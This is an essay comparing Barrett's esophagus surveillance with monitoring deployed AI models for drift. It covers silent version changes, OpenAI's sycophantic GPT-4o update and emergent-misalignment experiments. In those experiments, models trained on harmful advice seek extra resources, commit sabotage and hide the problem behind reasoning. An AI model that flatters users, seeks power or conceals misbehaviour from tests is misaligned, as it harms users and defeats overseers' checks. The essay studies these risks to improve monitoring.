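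In May 2026, UK AISI drew on 25 interviews with experts to forecast, in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, that oversight would become harder. The institute then used its pre-release tests of frontier models to track the properties that make monitoring possible. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

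This is the best case for regular measurement of AI systems. The change seems to be gradual and mostly in one direction, and the researchers predicted it before measuring it. But no individual model deteriorated. If the institute had tested the same snapshot in May and December, it would probably have found no change. The trend appears only when comparable tests are applied to successive models. The medical equivalent is closer to tracking a disease across generations than to following one patient.

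A company can also miss such a trend if it compares each new model only with the one before. If every release scored 3% lower than its predecessor on some measure of monitorability, and the company tolerated any fall of less than 5%, the next ten releases would all pass, even though the tenth would score 26% lower than the original model. Comparing each release with a fixed baseline would reveal the decline, but only if the old test still works on the new models.

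### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o is the best documented sudden change, because the company published a detailed account of it a few days later. GPT-4o was then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI had already released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, all under the same name.

To produce an update, OpenAI first trains the model on examples of good responses. The model then writes answers to prompts, and OpenAI uses reward signals to score them for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. OpenAI adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The weighting of the signals matters because a model can learn to score well on one at the expense of another.

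OpenAI's April 2025 update combined several changes, involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, that had each looked beneficial alone. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, but people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. Besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

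The release went as follows:

| Date in April 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | Began to release the update |
| Friday 25 | Completed the release |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 | Monitored early use and feedback, and concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable |
| Late Sunday 27 | Changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly |
| Monday 28 | Began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

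Users therefore had the faulty version for at most about five days. By the formula in the first section, a test on a fixed day each month would have had a one-in-six chance of falling in that period, and a yearly test about a one-in-73 chance.

More frequent tests of the same kind would not have helped, though. OpenAI tested the model just before release and still missed the problem. The automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) and went ahead because the other results were good. Similarly, a Barrett's endoscopy done on schedule can miss abnormal tissue if the doctor doesn't take a biopsy from the right spot.

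OpenAI noticed the fault through real use, which is more like an at-need examination than a scheduled one. It could reverse the change because it still had the earlier version. Its account, understandably for one written within a week, gives no figure for how much more sycophantic the model became and only a provisional explanation of the cause. OpenAI also admitted that it had not announced the update proactively, because it expected the change to be subtle. An outside tester who had examined GPT-4o on 23 April would therefore have had little reason to test it again on the 25th.

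### Anthropic's serving faults

A company can also change a system's behaviour by accident while the weights stay the same. Between early August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that answers were getting worse. The cause was three separate faults in the software that runs the models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, one fault sent some requests to the wrong servers, another put odd characters or broken code into answers, and the third made the system choose lower-quality responses more often than it should have.

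*Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) reproduces Anthropic's dates for two faults in its Claude models. The first affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, and its impact grew from 29 August. This routing fault affected up to 16% of requests, according to *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026). The second affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. Anthropic had earlier reported a problem with two larger models, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, that lasted 56.5 hours. The company had found the causes by 12 September and closed the incident on 17 September, according to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025).

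To a user, these faults would have seemed more like gradual deterioration than the GPT-4o update did. The first fault began small and got worse over 30 days, so a weekly test would have had about four chances to find it. But each test would have needed enough requests to include some that the fault affected, and a way to recognise them. InfoQ (2025) reports that the faults first looked like normal variation in performance, and Anthropic admitted that they had gone unnoticed internally for too long.

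The case also shows that a version number does not guarantee consistent answers. A customer who recorded the exact snapshot in July and checked it again in late August could have found worse answers, even though the name and weights were the same. Patients have no real equivalent of this. The closest would be a faulty hospital camera that makes a healthy esophagus look diseased, except that the fault in the AI system affects users as well as examiners.

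### Two tests of one name

Researchers have compared versions of the same chatbot since at least 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou tested the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chishti and colleagues cite the study's best-known result, that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10%. This measure is strict because a correct program can fail if the model adds formatting around the code. The models are now obsolete, but the study included a check that many later studies lack, measuring how often the same version gave a different answer when asked again. Kaplan (2026) reports in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that this happened 2.8% and 7.0% of the time for the two models. Random variation of that size probably can't explain a fall of 42 percentage points.

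Without such a check, a tester can mistake chance for drift. When Chishti and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 for a database function, the code passed all their tests one day and failed one the next. They suggested that an unannounced change to the infrastructure was the cause. But they ran each prompt only three to five times and found that identical prompts sometimes passed and sometimes failed, so chance is at least as good an explanation.

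Kirgis and colleagues found a much larger difference under a more recent model name. In early October 2025, they tested GPT-5 through OpenAI's API, which lets other software send requests to a model. They compared their results with a mid-August run of SpiralBench, an automated test of how chatbots respond to delusional users. Both tests used the model name gpt-5-chat-latest. The researchers compared only the 14 opening prompts that both tests had used, and the same GPT-5 snapshot graded all the replies. It checked for four harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and four helpful ones, such as disagreeing with the user, and rated the strength of each from one to three.

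In August the harmful behaviours outweighed the helpful ones by about ten to one, but in October the ratio was roughly reversed. GPT-4o, which the researchers also tested through the API, scored about the same on both dates, so a general change in the test is unlikely to explain the reversal.

The size of the reversal is less certain than its direction. The comparison uses 14 conversations per date, and human graders who scored the October conversations put the helpful behaviours ahead by only about 2.6 to one. Kirgis and colleagues describe the version as unchanged, but only the name stayed the same. OpenAI's documentation said that the name pointed to whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT was using at the time. Either way, someone who had tested the model in August and relied on the result in October would have been wrong, this time by thinking the system more dangerous than it was.

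The same study found that the route used to access a model can matter almost as much as the date. This table shows the human graders' October scores, which combine how often a behaviour occurred per turn with how strong it was.

| Model and route | Harmful behaviours | Helpful behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o through the API | 12.70 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | 7.40 | 2.39 |
| GPT-5 through the API | 1.95 | 5.05 |
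| GPT-5 in ChatGPT | 2.26 | 3.22 |

OpenAI offered the two API names so that developers could test the models used in ChatGPT. Yet GPT-4o produced about 70% more harmful behaviour through the API than in ChatGPT, while GPT-5 did slightly better through the API. System prompts, filters and tools could all explain these gaps. Most researchers use the API because it is cheap and easy to automate, so they may be testing a different system from the one most people use.

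### What outsiders can verify

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined whether someone outside a company could detect such changes from public information. They define a silent update as a change that affects users' experience of a system but is not disclosed with a named version and date. They scored nine companies that provide their own models on 29 questions about topics such as version names, change logs and safety evaluations. The average score was 16.4 out of 37, with OpenAI highest at 23 and Meta lowest at 8.

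| Practice | Companies out of nine |
|---|---|
| Offers dated or versioned model names | 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documents names that customers can fix to one snapshot | 5 |
| Publishes which snapshot each general name currently points to | 2 |
| Identifies the exact snapshot it evaluated, by a name customers can use | 1 (in part) |
| Lets an outsider confirm that the served model is the one it evaluated | 0 |

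Most of the companies publish safety evaluations, but outsiders cannot verify that the evaluated model is the one that answers a request. OpenAI's GPT-5 safety report, for example, gives results for systems called gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking. Customers can request a snapshot dated 7 August 2025, but the report does not specify whether that is the version OpenAI tested. Anthropic came closest to providing this link by naming a fixed snapshot, but an outsider still had to take its word that the service used the same snapshot, system prompt and filters. None of the seven companies with both a chatbot and an API disclosed which dated snapshot the chatbot was running.

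DeepSeek's change log contains the clearest example of a model changing while its name stayed the same. Customers could request deepseek-chat continuously from May 2024, and over nineteen months that name covered ten documented releases, or about one every two months. Yearly examinations of deepseek-chat would have missed roughly five models in between, though the company did at least record the changes.

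The zero in the last row reflects what companies disclose, and does not mean that they secretly serve different models from the ones they test. One person assigned the scores, although a co-author then audited the evidence. Abraham and Bucknall also found that it is technically possible to check whether a served model is the one that was tested. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, identifies each version by a code computed from its contents. A tester can record the code and later confirm that the service is running an identical copy. This would be harder for a large commercial chatbot with changing prompts, filters and tools, but even a dated record of those changes would help.

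### Version drift and product drift

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) gives terms to the two kinds of change in the cases so far: version drift and product drift. In version drift, a name still refers to the same model, but the provider changes how it serves the model. Examples are Anthropic's faults and its return of Claude Fable 5 to service on 1 July 2026 with a new safety filter and unchanged weights. In product drift, the name comes to refer to a different model, or the provider withdraws the model. Examples are OpenAI's GPT-4o update and Google's decision on 8 October 2026 to send requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash.

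An outsider often can't tell whether a deployed system has changed gradually or suddenly. Facchini asked models from five providers to decide how much to invest in a startup, varying only the founder's name and university. The audit included a dated GPT-4.1 snapshot, which OpenAI presents as fixed. Facchini sent it 5,400 requests on 14 September 2025 and repeated them a year later.

The snapshot's pattern of preferences had changed. It offered founders from elite universities an average of €16,950 more than other founders in 2025, and €12,966 more in 2026. An advantage for founders with French names over those with White American names disappeared. Taken together, the nine effects Facchini measured had changed by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.005), although no single effect had done so under the stricter of two statistical tests. When Facchini repeated the audit five weeks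 later, the results were close to those from September 2026, which makes ordinary variation between runs a less likely explanation.

This is moderate evidence that even a pinned snapshot can drift, but it does not show how. OpenAI could have changed its infrastructure or replaced the model. The 2025 records do not name the model that answered, so Facchini identified it from the program that had sent the requests. Models can also change over shorter intervals, as when Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite universities grew noticeably within five weeks under an unchanged name.

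All four of Facchini's original models had also disappeared from the service Facchini used, or had a shutdown date, within two years of release.

| Model tested in September 2025 | Released | End of service | Approximate life in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 snapshot | April 2025 | January 2027 (scheduled) | 21 |
| Mistral Large | November 2024 | May 2026 | 18 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | June 2026 | 16 |
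| DeepSeek-V3.1, on one hosting service | August 2025 | May 2026 | 9 |

None of these models would have lasted the three years between the 62-year-old's endoscopies. Providers' stated notice of a shutdown ranged from none to six months. OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months, although their own policies specified six.

### What plays the part of the patient

A stored snapshot of a model is more like a biopsy on a glass slide than a patient. It is the most obvious candidate for monitoring because its weights stay the same and a tester can repeat an experiment on it, but it can't deteriorate or harm anyone while in storage. It can drift only as part of a deployed system, which has other parts to examine as well.

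Successive models are useful for studying traits that persist from one release to the next. In Facchini's audit, all 16 test runs, across five providers, favoured founders from elite universities. That preference seems common to current models, and an unbiased result from the next release would be surprising. Monitorability has likewise declined across successive models. However, like a patient's family history, results from earlier releases can justify an examination of the model in use but not replace it. DeepSeek's older model favoured elite founders mainly by giving more money to those it funded. Its successor favoured them mainly by funding them more often, so an auditor who looked only at the amounts would have missed most of its bias.

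That leaves the product, the deployed system that people reach under a particular name. It is the best candidate because users rely on it and it can harm them, and its name often lasts for years. However, the system can change while the name stays the same. Each examination would therefore need to record the snapshot and the rest of the configuration, much as a patient's notes record an operation. A clean result would remain good evidence only until one of those components changed, and for less time if the users or connected data were also changing.

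On this definition, only some systems meet the first condition for surveillance. A hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own computers can keep the weights fixed for as long as it likes and knows when it has altered anything else. A company that runs its own chatbot can keep a complete record, although Anthropic's experience suggests that such a company may not notice every fault. Regulators, researchers and business customers can examine a product with the same name every few months, but at present they usually cannot tell whether it is the same system they examined last time.

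## Early signs of failure, in tissue and in models

Repeatedly examining the same patient or AI system helps only if there is a warning sign to find before the harm happens. In Barrett's esophagus that sign is dysplasia, which is a real warning sign, though pathologists often disagree about it. AI researchers have measured something similar in models they trained on bad advice, but nobody has followed such models in use to see how often the early sign leads to harm.

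### How pathologists grade dysplasia

Pathologists sort biopsies into four categories: negative for dysplasia, indefinite, low-grade and high-grade. Reid and colleagues defined these in 1988, along with a fifth for very early cancer, and a 1998 consensus meeting in Vienna agreed on the version still in use, according to the review *Gastro-Esophageal Junction Precancerosis*. The two grades of dysplasia differ mainly in how disordered the cell nuclei and glands are. In high-grade dysplasia, the nuclei may be three or four times the size of a lymphocyte (a type of white blood cell), and the glands may branch at odd angles. Severe changes in either the cells or the glands are enough for a high-grade diagnosis, though most cases have both.

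Foveolar dysplasia, which resembles the stomach lining, does not fit this description. Its nuclei stay fairly regular even when it is high-grade, so the pathologist has to rely more on how tightly the glands are packed. Low-grade foveolar dysplasia is hard to tell from ordinary stomach tissue, especially when the tissue is inflamed.

Inflammation also makes the more common type harder to diagnose. Acid reflux injures the lining, and healing tissue can look much like low-grade dysplasia. Pathologists use "indefinite" when they cannot tell the two apart. Wani and colleagues advise repeating the endoscopy while these patients take strong acid-suppressing drugs, because the drugs should reduce inflammation but not true dysplasia. They cite a group of 242 patients, 76% of whom had no dysplasia during follow-up.

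Wani and colleagues cite pooled rates of progression to high-grade dysplasia or cancer of 1.5% a year after an indefinite result and 1.7% a year after a diagnosis of low-grade dysplasia. An indefinite result should be clearly less worrying than a low-grade one, and the rates are probably this close because many of the low-grade diagnoses were wrong.

### Disagreement over low-grade dysplasia

Researchers measure agreement between pathologists with a statistic called kappa, which allows for the agreement they would reach by chance:

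κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For *Discordance Among Pathologists in the United States and Europe* (2017), Vennalaganti and colleagues had seven pathologists discuss the criteria for low-grade dysplasia and then review 72 slides. Agreement was measured by kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Kappa was 0.43 for high-grade dysplasia, 0.22 for no dysplasia and 0.11 for low-grade dysplasia, according to Medical Xpress (2017).

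To see how low 0.11 is, suppose two pathologists each call 30% of slides low-grade. If they chose those slides at random, they would agree on 58% of all slides (0.3² + 0.7²). With a kappa of 0.11, they would agree on only 63%.

Other studies have found somewhat better agreement but the same pattern. *Advances in the Diagnosis of Barrett's Esophagus* gives a kappa of 0.24–0.27 for separating tissue without dysplasia from indefinite or low-grade cases, and 0.58–0.62 for separating high-grade dysplasia or cancer from everything milder. Pathologists are therefore least reliable at the early stage, when surveillance would gain the most time.

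Pathologists also make mistakes about high-grade dysplasia. An older review, *Barrett's Esophagus*, describes a study in which three experienced gastrointestinal pathologists rechecked high-grade diagnoses by general pathologists. The three reviewers downgraded nearly 40% of the patients, including 11% in whom they found no dysplasia.

### What expert review changes

Because of this disagreement, guidelines recommend a second opinion from an expert. *Advances in the Diagnosis of Barrett's Esophagus* describes the best evidence for this, a group of 147 patients whom community pathologists had diagnosed with low-grade dysplasia. Experts downgraded the diagnosis in 85% of them. The patients whose diagnosis the experts confirmed progressed to high-grade dysplasia or cancer at a rate of 13.4% a year, compared with 0.49% for the others.

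The original label had therefore covered two groups, about 22 patients at high risk and about 125 with roughly the same risk as someone without dysplasia. Their average progression rate would be about 2.4% a year, which is too low for the first group and too high for the second. The 13.4% rate for the smaller group is uncertain because it comes from so few patients. Wani and colleagues report that estimates for expert-confirmed cases range from 0.8% to 13.4% a year.

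Referral to an expert centre can also change the diagnosis because a more experienced endoscopist examines the patient again. In one meta-analysis, an estimated 47% of referred patients had their grade changed, and 27% of those referred with low-grade dysplasia had visible lesions that nobody had noticed. Katzka's *Winning the battle against Barrett esophagus and esophageal adenocarcinoma* cites this meta-analysis but gives the first figure as 59%, which is the top of the confidence interval, and applies the 27% to all referred patients. Wani and colleagues report that new samples taken by experts led to a more severe grade in 26% of patients referred with low-grade dysplasia.

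Pathologists at expert centres do not always grade reliably. In *Adherence to pre-set benchmark quality criteria to qualify as expert assessor*, ten gastrointestinal pathologists at Dutch Barrett's centres each graded 60 cases twice. Only three met the strict benchmarks for consistency with their own earlier answers, agreement with a reference diagnosis and how often they answered "indefinite".

Practice with feedback seems to improve pathologists' performance. In *Performance of gastrointestinal pathologists within a national digital review panel*, one of seven candidates met every benchmark on the first 40 cases. The group then discussed the cases, and five of the remaining six met the benchmarks on the next 40.

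The reference diagnosis in that second study was the consensus of five other pathologists, so the candidates may simply have learned to agree with their colleagues. Agreement is useful only if the shared judgement predicts cancer, so the follow-up of the 147 patients matters more than any kappa. It showed that the experts' grades separated a group that progressed from one that mostly did not.

### Two markers that might do better

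A chemical or computer test could avoid some of this disagreement. The most widely studied is a stain for p53, a tumour-preventing protein that the capsule sponge test also checks. Healthy cells contain only a little p53, so a pathologist looks for cells with far too much or, in some versions of the test, none.

Wani and colleagues pooled 29 studies of p53 staining. Among patients without dysplasia, about 5% had abnormal p53. These patients progressed to high-grade dysplasia or cancer at 7% a year, compared with 0.5% for those with normal p53. Among patients with low-grade dysplasia, 52% had abnormal p53, and they progressed at 11% a year, compared with 1% for those with normal p53.

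TissueCypher, a commercial test from Castle Biosciences, uses software to measure nine proteins, the shape of the nuclei and the structure of the tissue in a biopsy. It combines 15 features into a score from 0 to 10 and sorts patients into groups at low, intermediate or high risk of progression within five years.

The table below shows how the tests would perform in 1,000 patients over one year. Sensitivity is the share of progressing patients that a test flags, and specificity is the share of non-progressing patients that it clears. The first three rows use Wani and colleagues' figures, and the last row applies the same method to the sensitivity and specificity they report for TissueCypher's high-risk group alone.

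| Test and patients | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct alarms | False alarms | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p53, no dysplasia | 48% | 85% | 3 | 149 | 3 |
| p53, low-grade dysplasia | 85% | 68% | 15 | 315 | 2 |
| TissueCypher high or intermediate, no dysplasia | 52% | 85% | 3 | 149 | 3 |
| TissueCypher high only, no dysplasia | 37% | 96% | 2 | 40 | 4 |

Under the guideline's assumption, a patient without dysplasia has a 0.6% risk in the next year before p53 testing. An abnormal p53 result raises this to about 2%, and a normal result lowers it to about 0.4%. Both shifts are in the right direction, but neither is obviously large enough to change what a doctor should do.

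The one-year calculation somewhat understates how often TissueCypher's alarms are correct, because the test predicts progression over five years. About 30 of the 1,000 patients would progress in that time. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the test would give about 15 correct alarms and 146 false ones, so roughly one alarm in ten would be correct.

The p53 figures also conflict. The table implies a risk of 2% a year after an abnormal result, but the studies that followed patients found 7%. Most of the gap arises because the stain flags about 15% of patients in the table and 5% in the follow-up studies. Laboratories used different staining methods and definitions of "abnormal", which may explain part of the discrepancy. If the clean biopsies of the 62-year-old in the earlier example showed abnormal p53, his doctor could not be very confident which figure applied to him.

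The evidence for TissueCypher has other weaknesses. Of the 472 patients without dysplasia in the pooled studies, 112 progressed. This proportion is far higher than in ordinary practice because most of the studies selected patients who had progressed and compared them with others who had not. Only 48 patients had low-grade dysplasia. In that group, the test wrongly flagged about two-thirds of those who did not progress, and the results were compatible with the test being useless.

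The American guideline panel therefore made no recommendation for or against routine use of either test and called both questions a "knowledge gap". It wanted randomised trials and more prospective studies. It also did not know how doctors should act on a p53 result, because an abnormal stain might not mean enough risk to justify treatment and a normal one might not justify stopping surveillance. The final version, *AGA Clinical Practice Guideline on Surveillance of Barrett's Esophagus* (Wani, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), came out in November 2025 with the same position on both tests, as Guideline Central's *Comparing Barrett's Esophagus Guidelines* (2025) confirms.

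European and British guidelines support using p53 staining to help pathologists decide whether dysplasia is present, but do not rely on it to predict who will get cancer.

### What would count as dysplasia in a model

An AI equivalent of dysplasia would have to be more than an occasional wrong answer, because every model gives those. The best candidate comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in unrelated ways. Kaplan summarises the main experiments. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure computer code, and it then gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to code, such as that AI should enslave humanity. The same code had little effect when they presented it as educational. The model seems to have learned from the apparent intention behind the code as well as from the code itself.

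Researchers disagree about whether to describe the model as acquiring a new tendency to do harm or as losing some of the good behaviour its developer trained into it. Kaplan prefers the second account, which fits the finding that fine-tuning on entirely harmless examples can also make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests.

Bad behaviour of this kind can be too rare to notice. Kaplan cites Dickson's study of nine open models, in which 0.68% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 0.07% before. A tester who asked one of these models 100 questions after the training would have about an even chance of seeing no misaligned answers.

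The visible signs can also disappear while the problem remains. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks became misaligned in several other ways, including sabotage. After they gave it more safety training on chat-style prompts, its answers in chat tests improved, but it continued to misbehave when it worked as an agent, so chat tests alone would not have revealed the problem.

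### Reading a trait inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can look for a change there instead. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers collect activations from responses that show a trait, such as power-seeking, and from responses that do not. They find a direction in the activations that separates the two groups, and measure how far the model's activations shift along it during fine-tuning.

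Chen and colleagues call such directions persona vectors. Nghiem and colleagues developed a related method, trait-space monitoring, for seven traits. They built it with four kinds of training data and tested it on three others, where it separated harmful from harmless fine-tuning almost perfectly, according to Kaplan. However, it gave no early warning, because it detected significant drift at about the point in training when the model's answers became measurably worse.

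### Kaplan's dose experiment

Kaplan tested whether an internal change could come before a visible one in two small open models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can write out its reasoning before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has no reasoning phase.

The training data consisted of 6,000 medical questions, each with a correct answer and a subtly harmful one. Kaplan fine-tuned copies of each model on all 6,000 questions, varied the share of harmful answers from 0% to 100%, and compared each copy with the one trained only on correct answers. Because every copy had the same amount of training on the same questions, this comparison separates the effect of the harmful content from the effect of fine-tuning in general.

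The main test, which was unrelated to medicine, measured whether a model would take opportunities to gain more resources, access or autonomy than its task required. It used 30 questions, each in six wordings, and another AI model classified the replies. Only a clear refusal of the extra resources counted as a good answer. The Qwen copy trained on correct advice gave good answers 97% of the time with reasoning on and 88% with it off.

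The first three rows of results below show how many points that percentage changed. The internal reading is for power-seeking in Qwen and is given as a share of the total shift between the 0% and 100% copies. The last two rows give the share of harmful answers to 240 medical questions that were not in the training data.

| Share of harmful training examples | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
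| Good self-interest answers, Qwen with reasoning | 0 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Good self-interest answers, Qwen without reasoning | 0 | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Good self-interest answers, Llama | 0 | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |
| Internal power-seeking reading, Qwen | 0% | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |
| Harmful medical answers, Qwen with reasoning | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
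| Harmful medical answers, Qwen without reasoning | 0% | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |

With reasoning on, Qwen appeared almost unaffected until three-quarters of its training examples were harmful. With reasoning off, the same model gave far fewer good answers, and its medical advice was harmful 42% of the time instead of 2%. The internal reading had also moved most of the way.

The early sign is clear by 50%, but the 25% column is weaker evidence. The 4.7-point fall there with reasoning off could have been chance, and the internal reading of 20% is only slightly larger than the 16% difference between two copies that Kaplan trained on the same data with different random starting points.

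A second training dataset, on risky financial advice, produced a similar effect in Llama, where good answers fell by 41 points. In Qwen with reasoning on, they fell by only 6 points, and that result disappeared when Kaplan excluded replies that took no position.

Harmful material in a conversation had no such effect. Kaplan put 100 harmful medical exchanges before each question, with the answers written as if the unmodified Qwen had given them, and the model's behaviour did not get worse. This is slightly reassuring about systems with long-term memory, but a test of one small model and one kind of material is not conclusive.

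### How a little reasoning hides the change

Kaplan also limited how much Qwen could reason before it answered. In this run, the 75% copy gave 21 points fewer good answers than the 0% copy when neither could reason. After 256 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of one), the gap was 5 points. In most of these runs, Kaplan cut the model off before it finished reasoning.

Kaplan found little sign that the model was planning something bad in its reasoning and then giving a good answer. Only 6 of 349 replies from the 75% copy combined misaligned reasoning with a good answer, about the same as in the copy trained on correct advice.

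One possible explanation is that the harmful training examples contained no reasoning, so they changed the model's direct answers more than its answers after thinking. If so, even a meaningless pause might help. When Kaplan replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, the gap at 75% fell from 23 points to 15, though this could have been chance.

Another explanation, compatible with the first, is that reasoning may let the model's original safety training override what it learned later. Real reasoning reduced the gap much more than dots did, which supports this explanation. Kaplan suggests testing the first explanation by adding reasoning to the harmful training examples and checking whether the problem still disappears when the model reasons.

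The experiment shows that a model can have a measurable problem that an ordinary test misses. Outsiders can look for such a problem by switching off the model's reasoning, which they can often do even if they cannot inspect its activations. Companies sometimes shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money, so the hidden behaviour could reach users without any further change to the model.

### A smooth cause and a sudden step

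In Kaplan's experiment, the internal reading rose gradually with the harmful share of the training data. But the model's answers with reasoning on barely changed up to a 75% share, then worsened by several points at 90%. Someone who had tested only at 25%, 50% and 75% would have seen almost no change and expected that to continue.

Suppose a company retrains a fresh copy of a model each month, and the harmful share of the training data rises by five percentage points each time. If the company tests every three months with reasoning on, it finds nothing through month 15 and then a clear fall at month 18. With reasoning off, it would see a clear fall by month 12, when the harmful share reaches 60%, giving it six more months to find the bad data.

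This complicates the distinction between slow and sudden drift, because a change that looks sudden to users may have been developing for months. Regular examinations could catch such a change early if they measured the right thing. But not every sudden change has such a history. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update and Anthropic's server faults had specific causes that began on particular days.

The step in Kaplan's results may also be less sharp than it looks. When Qwen ran out of space before answering, Kaplan discarded the attempt and asked again, which may have removed some of the worst cases. In the experiment that cut reasoning off instead, the 75% copy fell by about 4 points even with 4,096 tokens. Kaplan also trained only one copy at 90%, and ran some of the models being compared on different servers, which could shift results by up to 3 points. A real jump of several points between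 75% and 90% is still likely, because the copies at 95%, 99% and 100% were all clearly worse too.

It is unclear whether larger models behave the same way. Kaplan cites Chua and colleagues, who trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on similar medical advice and found misaligned answers even with reasoning on. They used only fully correct or fully harmful data, so their results do not show whether reasoning would hide the effect of a smaller share of harmful data. Kaplan also caused the drift deliberately. Few companies would knowingly train a model on thousands of harmful answers, and Kaplan did not test the kinds of update providers normally make.

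### When harmless changes look like early signs

Harmless training can change a model's internal readings in ways that look like early signs of failure, just as inflammation can look like dysplasia to a pathologist. Training Qwen on correct medical advice also moved its power-seeking reading, and this shift was about twice as large as the further shift added by harmful content. Yet the model trained on correct advice gave answers that were no more self-interested than the original model's.

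The remedies are also similar. Doctors suppress the acid and take new biopsies to see what remains after the inflammation has gone. Kaplan trained a matching copy on correct advice and measured how much further the harmful version had moved than the copy. A developer with the training data can make this comparison, but an outsider with only the finished model usually cannot.

Even after the "harmless" training, Llama refused 19 percentage points fewer harmful requests than the original model, and Qwen with reasoning off refused 31 points fewer. The choice of trait therefore matters. In a preliminary run on seven kinds of behaviour, Kaplan found no clear change in the overall score after fully harmful training, even though good answers on self-interest had fallen by about 18 points.

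Kaplan also counted how often Qwen ran out of space before it answered. The original model almost never did, but the copy trained on correct advice did so at least once on 30% of the questions, and the fully harmful copy on 40%. This is easy to measure and requires no judgement about the content of an answer. A rise in the count indicates that something has changed but hardly distinguishes good training from bad, so at most it could prompt a closer look.

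### The missing follow-up

Low-grade dysplasia is a useful warning sign despite the disagreement because researchers have followed thousands of people who had it. In the Danish cohort, these patients developed cancer at about five times the rate of patients without dysplasia. No comparable figure exists for a model with a shifted internal reading.

Kaplan's experiment used a separate copy of the model for each share of harmful training data, so the results are more like biopsies from eleven patients at different stages than repeated biopsies from one patient. More harmful training went with a larger internal shift and worse answers when reasoning was off. This does not show that a model with a small shift tends to develop a larger one, and the model's weights would not change without further training.

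Hidden drift may therefore be a poor match for dysplasia. The 75% copy already had the problem, and reasoning hid it. Hidden drift is closer to Barrett's tissue that remains after acid-suppressing tablets have cured a man's heartburn. Finding the problem early would still be valuable, but the danger would come mainly from someone switching off the reasoning or training the model further, rather than from the passage of time.

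AI researchers have one advantage over doctors in that they can switch off the model's reasoning and observe the effect, while doctors can't make a patient's dysplasia progress as an experiment. But the results still come from test questions. Nobody has shown how many real users would receive harmful advice from such a model, or whether a model that accepts extra resources in a chat test would take them if it had the chance.

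The p53 studies suggest how much this matters. Suppose 1% of fine-tuned models go on to cause serious harm, and an internal reading flags 90% of them along with 15% of the rest. Among 1,000 models, it would flag 9 correctly and about 149 falsely, so only about 6% of the flagged models would go on to cause serious harm. The real figures could be much better or much worse. Measuring them would require a register of deployed systems, like the one proposed earlier, that records each model's internal reading at release. Without one, a developer who finds a shifted reading will not know whether to withdraw the model, test it more often or ignore the result.

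## What biopsies and test samples miss

An early sign is useful only if the examiner's samples include it. Endoscopists remove a small part of the Barrett's tissue, and AI testers see a far smaller part of what a model might do. Doctors have measured how often biopsies miss dysplasia and cancer, and much of what they learned applies to AI testing. Unlike tissue, a model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

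### How much of the lining biopsies cover

Dysplasia can be invisible even with a high-resolution camera, according to Vithayathil, Modolell and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of procedural time on dysplasia detection rate during endoscopic surveillance*. This is why the Seattle protocol includes biopsies of tissue that looks normal. The protocol spaces them evenly, but each one removes only about 15 square millimetres, and together they sample 4–6% of the Barrett's tissue, according to Curtius, Hazelton and colleagues (2015), in *A Multiscale Model Evaluates Screening for Neoplasia in Barrett's Esophagus*. A pathologist then usually examines less than a tenth of each biopsy, because the laboratory mounts only a few thin slices on slides.

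If dysplasia covers a share *f* of the tissue, a biopsy taken at random misses it with probability 1 − *f*, and the chance that at least one of *n* such biopsies hits it is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. The 62-year-old with the five-centimetre segment might have 16 biopsies. If dysplasia covered 5% of his Barrett's tissue, they would have a 56% chance of finding it. If it covered 2%, the chance would be 28%, and his doctor would need about 150 biopsies to raise it to 95%.

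This formula ignores the shape of the patch and the spacing of the biopsies. If the 2% is one compact patch that fits between neighbouring biopsy sites, no two biopsies can land in it, and even spacing raises the chance of hitting it to 16 × 2% = 32%. For scattered specks with the same total area, the chance would be closer to 28%. The formula also underestimates the chance of detection by treating each biopsy as a point, and overestimates it by assuming that the pathologist recognises any dysplasia in the sample.

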